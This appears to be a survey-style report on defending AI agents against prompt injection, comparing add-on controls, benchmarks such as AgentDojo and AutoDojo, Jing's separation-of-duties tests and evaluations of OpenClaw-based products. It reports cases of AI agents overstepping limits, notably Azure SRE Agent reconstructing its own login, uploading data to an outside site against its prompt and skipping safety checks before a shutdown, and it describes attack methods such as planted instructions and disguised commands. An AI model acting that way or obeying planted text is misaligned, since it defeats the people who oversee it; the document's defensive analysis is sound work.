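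The cost of a second model is easier to limit. Willison notes that extracting an address is simpler than writing a plan, so a smaller, cheaper model can do the quarantined work. That model could even run on the user's own computer, so the company that supplies the planning model would never see the user's emails. On WASP, PRUDENTIA took about as many turns as the undefended agent, although that test required little reading. Kolluri and colleagues accept that such designs generally use more tokens.

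### Flow control as an add-on

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as an experimental feature that developers must turn on. FIDES runs as middleware, code that the framework calls before and after each tool call. By default, it puts untrusted results in variables and uses a quarantined model to read them. GitHub's command-line programming assistant, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support, which is off by default.

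Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with a hidden request to read a file of passwords and post its contents in a public comment. The developers let the main model read the report directly, so the request might fool it. The agent may then read the password file, but the contents are labeled "private", and the commenting tool accepts only public data. The framework blocks the comment, or asks a person to approve it if the developer has chosen that option.

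The shop could use the same feature, but would have to set it up carefully. In Microsoft's example, the limit on confidential data applies to a whole tool, but the shop uses one Slack tool for both the warehouse and the drivers. A limit strict enough for the drivers would also block messages to the warehouse about customers' orders. The shop could use a separate tool for each channel, or a rule that looks up the channel's members.

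Coverage is also incomplete in both products. Copilot CLI applies flow rules only to selected tools from GitHub's own server, so other tools can bypass them. In Agent Framework, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. Microsoft says developers can turn on the protection later without changing their tools, but if the shop did this without labelling `read_database`, the customer list would count as public data. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That default would be safer but would interrupt more agents that currently work.

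Another limitation is that once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text. *APPA* offers a possible remedy that can also be added to ordinary agent loops and gateways. It opens a separate branch for the agent when needed, which confines the information in the prompt, but it can't undo any external actions the branch has already taken. *SPA* (2026) deals with agents that persist across requests, and has them plan before they read.

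These additions change what the planning model reads and which calls it can make. The change is as deep as CaMeL's, but a developer can attach them to an existing framework. A manipulated model can't alter a label just by writing text, but the middleware runs inside the framework's process, so like any in-process check it is exposed to hostile code there. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their monitor, which doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. The risk is small for the shop's assistant, which has two tools and can't run code. A programming agent with a shell would need to run its commands in a sandbox that can't reach the process holding the labels.

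## Measuring how well each approach holds under attack

Progent, Kairos and FIDES each stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but the results don't show how the three systems compare, because their developers tested them separately, with different models and policies. Each team also tested its own defence, mostly with attack texts written before the defence existed.

### What a fair test needs

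An attacker whose first ticket fails can rewrite it and send another, so a test should let the attacker adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences. Their success rates were above 90% against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had found rates near zero. The attacker should also know how the defence works, since Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design rules out protection that depends on secrecy.

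A test also needs repeated runs if a language model makes any of the decisions. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, had three models judge the same cases five times each, at the setting that should make their answers most repeatable. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

The test should include legitimate tasks because a system that refuses everything stops every attack. Legitimate tasks also expose bugs. In Jing's own system, a programming error made two kinds of request fail every time, and the software recorded each failure as a refusal. This made the system look stricter in the attack figures, although part of it had stopped working.

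*LEANGUARD* (2026) shows how to measure a guard's effect on both policy violations and task completion. It adds a guard to agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed data. With it, no call that the policy forbids went through, and the agents completed 70.9% of their tasks instead of 72.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. That completion rate depended on the guard explaining its refusals to the agent. When it gave no reason, completion fell to 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be chance.

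Finally, a comparison should change only one mechanism at a time. *ActPlane* (2026) runs five enforcement systems on the same 190 simulated records of programming work. It must translate each rule into each system's format, so a poor result may reflect a poor translation. *guardscope* (2026) removes the model and replays the same list of actions through each control. A run counts only if the control first refuses an action that its policy forbids. Without this check, a sandbox that had started but wasn't yet enforcing anything would appear to let every attack through.

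### AgentDojo and AutoDojo

AgentDojo plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads during a simulated job, such as a transaction record. The agent's tools change a simulated bank account or mailbox, so the test can check afterwards whether the agent did the user's job, the attacker's, both or neither. Researchers usually report the attack success rate and the share of jobs the agent completes when there is no attack.

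The attack texts are fixed, which lets a filter score well by recognising their wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, added an attacker that rewrites them. Their attacker is an outsider who can plant a text x, such as a hotel review, where many people's agents will read it. He can't see inside the agents or tell which defence they use, but he can count how many payments reach his account. His score for the text is therefore

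S(x) = the number of cases in which the agent carries out his goal after reading x.

AutoDojo starts with known attack texts and scores each one. A language model then studies the scores, guesses what kind of defence is blocking the weaker texts, and writes a new version, which AutoDojo scores in turn. After six rounds the attacker keeps the best text. Against agents running GPT-4o mini, six rounds were enough to undo much of the protection that filters seemed to give:

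| Defence | How it works | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | limits tool calls to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Defences that restrict actions resisted attacks better. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, well above the 1.0% that Progent's developers reported from a different test. Rewriting the attack text gave the attacker no advantage over using the fixed text. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

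The PIGuard and ProtectAI filters also cut task completion by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced completion from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE, another design that tracks where values come from, each reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also built ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

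The choice of model can hide all these differences, because a test is informative only if the attack can succeed against the agent without the defence. The fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 agent only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that agent would appear to work.

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's jobs by how much the user leaves to outside text, and found that vaguer requests are more dangerous. When the request specified everything, the fixed attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o mini agent 43.3% of the time. The rate rose to 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount of a bill, and to 87.5% when the user asked it to do whatever a to-do list said. In the last case, an attacker can just add an item to the list, without writing anything that looks like an instruction to ignore the user. PIGuard's results under AutoDojo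 followed the same pattern, but Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of job.

When the shop asks its agent to "answer this delivery enquiry", much of what the agent does depends on the customer's ticket. An average over all AgentDojo tasks would therefore probably understate the shop's risk, at least if the shop relied on a filter.

AutoDojo's attacker is fairly weak, with only six rewrites and no knowledge of the defence, so a more determined attacker could do better. AutoDojo also assumes that nobody tampers with the framework or the defence. It can show how well a rule resists persuasive text, but a hook and a separate gateway with the same rules would get the same score, even though hostile code could disable the hook but not the gateway.

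### Jing's separation-of-duties study

Jing's study covers some of what AutoDojo leaves out, because the attacker in Jing's tests already controls the agent and tries to get harmful commands past the checks. Jing, an independent researcher in China, built a system that divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate and its rules are stored where the agent can't change them.

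The test has 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 bypass attacks, which disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way
- 31 attacks on approvals, such as changing a script after the gate has approved it
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file

Jing ran eight versions of the system, from direct execution with no checks to the version he would deploy. The main comparison uses 117 of the bypass attacks, because the other five contain garbled commands that Windows would never run.

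| Version | Bypass attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All the software checks | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a second check of the file just before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox (as deployed) | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The table omits a version that accepts only structured requests, since just 18 of the attacks apply to it, and two intermediate versions.

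Most steps change several things at once, but the last two rows each add a single mechanism. The second check of the file was meant for attacks on approvals, where it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It did nothing against disguised commands. Before Jing added the check, an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and run it, as in Watson's attack on wrappers. In a live test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. None of them ran after the check was added.

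The sandbox made the larger difference, reducing successful bypasses from 36 to 9. Windows lets a program refer to one file in several ways, including shortened names and links, and a script can also reach it through Python. A gate that checks commands has to account for each of these. The sandbox applies its limit when a command tries to change the file, regardless of how the command is written.

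The sandbox also caused all of the refused tasks. Jing's simulation originally refused 11 of the 54 tasks, but five of these only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The other six were genuine refusals, which arose because the gate allows work in a temporary folder that the sandbox does not let the agent change. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. A team could probably avoid most of these refusals by giving the two controls the same list of folders.

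### Instructions without enforcement

Jing also tested whether a prompt could replace the gate. He told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 of the cases five times. Across all calls, 94.7% of the bypass attempts succeeded.

The 94.7% figure is a poor estimate of how often models ignore a safety instruction, because Jing's headline figures treat a request for approval as though somebody had granted it. He chose this rule to represent an agent that approves its own requests, but it means that a model could follow its instructions, ask for approval and still count as having failed. GPT-6 Astra's bypass rate was 100% under this rule, although it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls. The rate would be lower if a careful person answered those requests. The rule doesn't favour the gate, because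 it also applies to the gate's figures.

Prompts worked much better in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) than in Jing's study. Without the policy, the agent carried out forbidden calls in over 98% of the threatening cases. Including the policy in its prompt reduced the rate to between 13% and 15%. A separate guard model, trained for the purpose, reduced it to about 8%. The agent in that test had a detailed policy to follow, while Jing's models were given a general instruction and a series of disguised commands. In both studies, a check outside the agent let fewer forbidden actions through than a prompt did.

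### How far to trust Jing's figures

The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the bypass commands against the real sandbox. Some could not run or had no effect. Of the 66 that properly tested the sandbox, 5 (7.6%) did what the attacker wanted. This rate is close to the simulated one only by coincidence, because the five commands among the 94 that the simulation predicted would succeed were all different from the five that did.

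The five real successes varied in seriousness. Three deleted files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and a fourth was hard to interpret because of leftover test files. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted a file on another drive without any warning. The sandbox blocked changes outside the agent's folder on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that held the folder.

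Running the same commands with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence of its effect. In 88 valid pairs, the sandbox stopped 45 commands that ran without it, and no command ran only with the sandbox on. Turning the sandbox off also turned off a step that refuses requests for wider access, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the sandbox's effect, but that step had stopped only 4 of the original 94 commands.

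The headline figure of 7.7% also leaves out openly dangerous operations. Jing reports that the deployed version wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous actions, which matches 17 of the 74 cases in that group. Some of these may be requests for approval that his counting rule treats as granted. Even so, a reader who sees only the headline figure could easily mistake it for the share of all harmful actions that get through.

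Jing alone designed the system, wrote the attacks and scored the results, using a single Windows computer. He chose the list of cases before testing any version and didn't change it afterwards, which is good practice. But he used the results to find and repair four defects in the system, so the final version had an advantage on this list that it wouldn't have on a new one. The test also didn't include attacks rewritten after earlier ones had failed.

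Jing reports his mistakes in unusual detail. In one case, while the sandbox was off, two commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file. A check he had set up detected the change, and he restored the file. A team planning a similar test should run it on a disposable machine.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

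1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten attempts, Jing's figures give

- without the sandbox: 1 − 0.692¹⁰ ≈ 97%
- with the sandbox: 1 − 0.923¹⁰ ≈ 55%

A defence that stops more than nine attacks in ten would still probably fail within ten tries. But with the sandbox in place, an attacker would need about 46 attempts to reach the 97% chance of success that ten attempts give without it.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. The 7.7% is the share of different attacks that worked. Jing's gate is ordinary code, so it will keep blocking the same command unless something else changes, and an attacker gains nothing by sending that command ten times. Ten versions of the same trick may not help much either, because one rule can block them all.

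An attacker who learns from his failures, as AutoDojo's does, can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and once he finds a command that works he can keep using it. The defender can learn too. Ten strange tickets from one customer should attract attention, and the shop could block the sender after the third. The formula therefore can't predict what will happen to a particular shop, but it does show that a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

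### OpenClaw and five products built on it

Jing compared versions of one system, while *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compares finished products. Wang, Gao and colleagues, a different group from the AgentSpec researchers, ran the same 205 attacks on OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it. The attacks fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a break-in, from gathering information to stealing or destroying data.

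| Product | Where it runs and how it isolates the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| QClaw (Tencent) | user's computer, inside Tencent's security sandbox | 113 (55.1%) |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | user's computer | 102 (49.8%) |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI) | cloud or user's computer, with a filter for sensitive words | 84 (41.0%) |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | cloud, with separate sessions for risky work | 61 (29.8%) |
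| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | user's computer, with limits on which folders it may use | 50 (24.4%) |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | the same | 40 (19.5%) |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | cloud, with a sandbox | 33 (16.1%) |

These results don't correlate with isolation. QClaw did worst, even though Wang and colleagues describe its sandbox as providing "strict isolation". MaxClaw, which also has a sandbox, did best. Results also vary widely among the three products that can run in the cloud.

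This is weak evidence against sandboxes, because the products also use different language models. QClaw ran Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw ran GLM-4.6V, and nobody tested QClaw with its sandbox switched off. The failures counted in the study also include many actions that a sandbox isn't meant to prevent, such as an agent listing its own network settings. Those settings could help an intruder on an office computer but would reveal little in a disposable container. Such information-gathering accounts for 21 of MaxClaw's 33 failures.

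QClaw's other failures are harder to excuse. The agent disclosed credentials in 12 of 14 attempts and sent data out in 12 of 15. QClaw lets people control their own computers through the messaging service WeChat, so its sandbox may have to give the agent access to their files and network connection. If so, these failures resemble the shop's leak from inside a container.

Wang and colleagues recorded 47 successful attacks out of 84 (56%) against QClaw in the five categories that make up the tool-execution stage, but they give the total as 17 and conclude that QClaw protects this stage fairly well. The number 17 is correct for MaxClaw, so it may have been put in the wrong table. AutoClaw's figure for the same stage leaves out the category in which it did worst, and including it raises the attack success rate from about 24% to 42%. These corrections remove the study's main evidence that QClaw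 or AutoClaw can contain attacks that reach the point of running commands.

The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw, because Wang and colleagues tested both with Kimi K2.5. Attacks succeeded 50 times against OpenClaw and 84 times against KimiClaw. Attempts to move to other machines succeeded 1 time in 12 against OpenClaw and 8 times in 12 against KimiClaw. The framework and its setup therefore matter a good deal even with the same model. Changing the model within OpenClaw made a smaller difference, from 40 successes to 50. But KimiClaw differs from OpenClaw in its tools, terminal access and filter, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

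The study reports no results for legitimate tasks, so MaxClaw's figure could be low partly because the product does less. The study also can't show whether built-in security is better, because all five commercial products are based on OpenClaw, and QClaw's sandbox is a layer that Tencent added around OpenClaw.

### Comparing an added control with a built-in one

None of these studies tests the same control under attack both built into a framework and added from outside. Khan compared built-in pauses with an outside gate on the same frameworks, but the two differed in how they worked as well as where they were placed.

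*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) comes closer. It keeps the model and scenarios the same and changes only the enforcement, using a prompt alone, an external filter, or checks built into the software around the model. On one paired measure, the external filter and the built-in checks gave the same result in every scenario. That counts against the idea that an added control is always weaker, but the two controls weren't identical. The filter could pass, redact or refuse an answer, while the built-in checks could also substitute a safe answer prepared by ordinary code. The study also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker tried to disable either control.

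A direct test could use the shop's rule that customer details may go only to the warehouse channel. One version of the assistant would enforce the rule in the framework's source code, another in a hook, and a third in a gateway. All three would use the same model, tickets and wording of the rule. If the framework's own check and the hook run at the same point and receive the same information, they should make the same decisions about ordinary tool calls, whichever was written first.

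Differences are more likely to appear when the agent tries another route to Slack, when hostile code runs in its process, or when an update changes how the framework calls its tools. The test should include all three situations, along with enough ordinary delivery enquiries to show how much extra work each version creates for the staff.

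## Choosing between adding a layer and changing the framework

Without a direct test of the same control both as an add-on layer and as part of the framework, a team can't look up which approach stops more attacks. It has to decide based on its own deployment, and a framework that suits one deployment may be a poor choice for another.

### Five questions to answer first

1. What can the agent reach? The answer includes everything its credentials allow, whatever its instructions say. On Amazon's cloud service, for example, the permissions of an agent's role apply to every operation it performs, and AWS suggests temporary, narrower credentials for individual tools. Removing unneeded access should come first because it works with any framework and leaves less for the other controls to protect.
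2. Who can send it text? Web pages, emails and tool descriptions count as well as messages. If outsiders can write to an agent that holds private data and can also send data out, rules about single calls will leave a gap like the customer-list leak. The team then has to split the agent or track where data came from.
3. Which effects can nobody undo? A payment or a disclosed address needs a gate that holds that exact action until a person decides. A team can shorten this list. Rittenhouse and Johnson, as Help Net Security reports, want unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, which would make many deletions recoverable.
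4. Can the team force every channel through one check? If the agent has a few fixed tools, a hook or gateway may be enough. If it has a shell, the team needs an operating-system boundary underneath.
5. Who will maintain the policy? IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* quotes Ben Beath of Avanade, a Microsoft services company, whose rule is that no agent goes live without a named person to contact if it breaks. If nobody will look after a policy, the team should prefer controls that need few rules, such as a container with a single folder in it.

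A team needs a new framework less often than the debate suggests, because it can put narrower credentials, a sandbox and a gateway around the one it has. It needs to replace the framework, or change its agent loop, if the team's rules depend on where data came from and the framework doesn't record that. The same is true if no hook can block a tool call and no sandbox can contain the program.

### A personal assistant on a laptop

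Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on her laptop to answer email, book travel and tidy her files. The assistant can reach whatever her user account can. Anyone who knows her email address can send it text. She can't recall an email once the assistant has sent it. The assistant also has a shell, so tool calls aren't the only way it can act, and she doesn't want to maintain a policy.

An added permission layer can handle the few actions a user would want to confirm, such as a purchase or a message to someone new. Users shouldn't rely on it for much more, because OpenClaw's plugins all run in the same process.

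Isolation matters more here, and she can add it without changing assistants. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, in which Windows itself restricts the files and network that an agent's code can use. Windows can also run the agent in a separate session, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. OpenClaw already uses these containers.

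OpenClaw's maintainers point out that a boundary around the whole program still leaves the shell and the credentials together inside it. So she should also turn on OpenClaw's own sandbox, which runs commands separately from the program that holds the credentials. Without the sandbox, OpenClaw's list of approved addresses restricts only software that follows it, and a shell command can bypass the list by opening its own connection.

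None of this stops a stranger from using an email to trick the assistant into forwarding her private mail, since sending mail is part of its job. She could instead limit the assistant to drafting replies and send them herself. Switching to NanoClaw wouldn't prevent this either, but it would give her isolation by default. Switching is also easiest for users like her, who have only a few chat accounts to reconnect and no colleagues to retrain.

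### A coding agent in a company

A company's coding agent reads bug reports, documentation and packages that outsiders wrote, and it needs a shell. Version control can reverse most of its edits, but it can't undo the leak of a key. Unlike the laptop owner, the company probably has a security team that can maintain a policy.

The first step should be to isolate the whole agent by running it in a container or virtual machine with the project's files, access to a short list of network destinations, and no production credentials. Developers may not have to give up their preferred tools. According to Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and OpenCode can run unmodified inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox.

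An added layer can then enforce rules that a sandbox can't easily express, such as which branch of the code the agent may change. For coding agents, AWS recommends controls on what the agent writes in the editor, followed by checks before the code reaches production. The later checks are especially useful because most companies already have some, they can run outside the agent's reach, and they apply to all code, whether a person or an agent wrote it. They can't stop the agent from sending out a secret while it works, so the network limits still matter.

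The layer also covers only agents the company knows about. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that Microsoft is extending its security tools to detect 60 types of agent on employees' computers. A company can then give a detected agent its own identity and apply access policies to it, even if its developers never integrated it with Microsoft's products. Microsoft has also announced permissions that last only as long as an approved task. But the article notes that an agent with exactly the right access can still follow a malicious instruction in a document.

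A design that fixes the plan before the agent reads anything would rule out much of what programmers want from a coding agent. It makes more sense for a narrow job such as sorting bug reports from the public. A company could give that job to a separate agent with no access to private code.

### A support service shared by rival shops

Now suppose a company sells the shop's support assistant to fifty shops, some of them competitors. Every shop's customers can send it text, and the shops' databases together hold many addresses. The assistant has only a few tools, so the company can put one gateway in front of all of them. The company also has engineers to maintain the policy, although each shop will want different rules.

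The gateway can limit refunds and restrict where each shop's messages go. It is a poor way to keep the shops' data separate, because every rule would have to identify the right shop on every call, and one mistake would show a shop its competitor's customers.

This deployment needs separation between shops built into its design. The service should determine the shop from an authenticated login before the model reads anything, then start an agent that has only that shop's database account, Slack connection and saved notes. AWS's *Design principles* similarly recommends separate memory, tools and communication channels for each customer, and warns that the agent itself is not a trust boundary. Shared memory is easy to overlook, but if one shop's customer plants an instruction in it, the assistant may follow it while working for another shop.

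Octopus Deploy's *Sandboxing AI Agents* argues that sandboxing matters little for shared agents with specific tasks, because their tools are ordinary web services that companies already know how to secure. The argument fits this assistant, provided that its tools check which shop each request is for. If the service later lets the agent write and run code, each shop's agent will need a sandbox too.

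Each OpenClaw Gateway is a single trust domain, so a service built on OpenClaw would need fifty separate installations. They would use more memory and take more work to update, but might still be cheaper than moving to another framework.

### How Microsoft moved control out of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft faced several of these problems with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in companies' cloud systems and can repair them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led Microsoft to rebuild the agent.

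In an early test, the agent's access to GitHub expired. It read its own framework's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new keys to disk. This was possible because the framework and the agent's commands shared a machine. Microsoft now runs the framework separately and gives each agent a small virtual machine for its commands. Mehta and Agarwal argue that a better check on the old machine wouldn't have been enough, since the agent could have read, changed or stopped the check.

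Another time, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition site. The network allowed this even though the prompt prohibited it. The new boundary blocks outgoing connections by default.

Tools still have to log in, so a proxy outside the virtual machine handles the real credentials. When `git` requests a key, it receives a placeholder that works once, for one operation on one repository. The proxy replaces the placeholder in the outgoing request with a short-lived credential. Microsoft didn't have to rewrite `git` or the other command-line tools to do this.

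The proxy can't hide secrets that appear in ordinary data. The agent once came across a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in its memory with a reminder to leave it alone. Microsoft is piloting a filter, so far only internally, that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

The remaining incident is harder to prevent with any boundary because the agent had the authority to act and used it wrongly. It was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe. Microsoft is building a separate guard that will judge each action by the operation, its target and whether the evidence is current. Until the guard is ready, the agent can read freely, a person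 must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions.

Microsoft also made the agent's tools, memory and credentials depend on the role of the person using it, so that a junior employee can't use an administrator's authority through a shared agent.

The approval rule is the clearest drawback. Mehta and Agarwal acknowledge that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". They give no figures for engineering time, speed, or incident numbers before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much the rebuild improved safety. Gaps also kept appearing. Microsoft recently found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another route that skipped the hooks.

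The product's documentation doesn't fully match the article. Microsoft's *Network integration*, from June 2026, lists unrestricted outgoing access as the default and recommends a stricter mode for production. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes a review mode that requires approval for changes and an autonomous mode in which the agent uses its own identity directly. It also rules out installing arbitrary packages, while the article says this is allowed inside the virtual machine. The descriptions may apply to different versions, but a customer who read only the article could assume that network access was restricted when the restriction hadn't been turned on.

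This was a retrofit by the framework's owner, as with Linux and Firefox. A company that uses somebody else's framework can copy the sandbox and the credential proxy, but it can separate the agent loop from the tools only if the framework allows them to run on different machines.

### What each route costs

A company that changes frameworks has to rebuild whatever it connected to the old one. OpenClaw's plugin kit has about 150 entry points, and even its chat channels and memory are plugins. A company that has written its own plugins would have to rewrite them, repeat its tests and probably run both systems for a while. Some features may be lost permanently, as happened when Firefox replaced its extension system.

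A new framework can also look safer than it is because fewer people have examined it. On 27 August 2026, OpenClaw's public repository listed 647 security advisories, while the repository of its rival, Hermes Agent, listed none. OpenClaw's maintainers have an obvious interest in saying that these counts describe what each project has disclosed and don't measure relative safety, but they are right.

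Replacing only the agent loop may take less work than changing the whole framework. OpenClaw can run the agent loops of Codex, GitHub Copilot or Claude Code as plugins while still managing the chat channels and sessions. However, an operator can configure OpenClaw to fall back to its built-in loop, and a check attached to one loop might not run in the other.

Adding a layer takes less work at first than changing the framework, but for as long as the agent runs, the company has to write rules for new tools and retest the hook after every framework update. Speed is seldom a problem. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, evaluates a policy in under 0.1 milliseconds. The layer itself also changes, as when Microsoft replaced its toolkit's policy component within months of launch. If the company also monitors for unusual behaviour, Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data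 before tuning the alerts, and the riskiest agents keep running in the meantime.

The most dangerous drawback is a false sense of coverage. A renamed field can disable a rule without causing an error, and Microsoft found that an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after it was connected. One easy precaution is to schedule a harmless call that the policy forbids, such as a post to an empty test channel, and raise an alarm if the call succeeds.

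### A day's refusals

Both routes also cost staff time whenever a control refuses legitimate work. Jing's test of a sandboxed agent found a refusal rate of 11.1%. For an agent that makes 200 legitimate actions a day, that would mean

200 × 0.111 ≈ 22 refusals.

If a member of staff spends three minutes on each refusal, handling them all takes a little over an hour. The effect on whole tasks could be worse. If a task needs ten actions and each has an independent 11.1% chance of refusal, about 69% of such tasks will have at least one action refused.

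These figures are too uncertain for a company to plan its staffing around. Jing's rate comes from six refusals in 54 tasks, and statistical uncertainty alone allows for about 10 to 44 refusals a day. All six came from the same mismatch over a temporary folder. The daily number therefore depends on how often an agent uses such a folder, and could range from zero to far more than 22. Refusals with a common cause also tend to occur together, so the 69% estimate is probably too high for most workloads. An agent that retries a refused action will also add refusals without doing more work.

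The company can get a better estimate by running the policy on its own agent for a few weeks in a mode that records what it would have refused without blocking anything, as Android did when it introduced SELinux. Staff can then sort the refusals by cause and fix the most common causes before turning on enforcement. The new policy doesn't protect the agent during the trial, so the trial is safer with low-risk work.

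### Current guidance and who sells it

Rittenhouse and Johnson summarise their advice as "The model is never the control". They want a policy engine to check every tool call and refuse any that no rule allows. High-impact actions should go to a person, however confident the model is. If an agent crosses a set limit, the system should suspend it without waiting for confirmation. When something goes wrong, containment should revoke the agent's credentials, block its network access, disable its tools and restrict its data, all at once.

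This advice is sensible, but Rittenhouse works for AWS, which sells a product that implements much of it. AWS recommends default-deny checks outside the agent's reasoning loop and provides them through its AgentCore service, with rules written in a language called Cedar. Rittenhouse and Johnson name both Cedar and Open Policy Agent, an open-source alternative, so a reader can follow the advice without buying AgentCore.

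NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026, puts the check further from the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* explains that each OpenShell sandbox has a supervisor that compares outgoing requests with the policy. An optional part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor. According to NVIDIA (2026), this processor sits on the only path between the agent and its model in the company's largest reference system, so Sentry can monitor the traffic there without relying on the agent's software. NVIDIA says Sentry can stop or quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

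NVIDIA compares this with the way browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages. Firefox made that change years after its first release, and OpenShell can likewise be wrapped around agents that people already use. OpenShell is open source and can run on other companies' processors. Sentry needs supported NVIDIA hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon, not left to the agent* (2026), so it is of little use to the laptop owner.

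Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, said that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if AI laboratories had used it for their tests. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports no test of this claim. A boundary outside the agents' software might well have helped, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still got out through a package service. NVIDIA sells the hardware that Sentry needs and has since bought Hugging Face.

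Version 1.0 of the AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, contains 191 testable requirements at three levels. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least the second level. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a blog post about the April draft, paraphrases a requirement that application code, never the model, must enforce access control. An assistant protected only by a system prompt would fail this requirement, but either a hook or a gateway could meet it, so it doesn't settle where to put the check. OWASP also suggests using specific requirements to evaluate suppliers, which lets buyers judge a product against a list its seller didn't write.

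Companies can follow much of this advice without buying anything new. Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that they can build a sandbox from the firewall rules and separated networks they already use, though the article opens with a message from JumpCloud, which sells software for governing agents.
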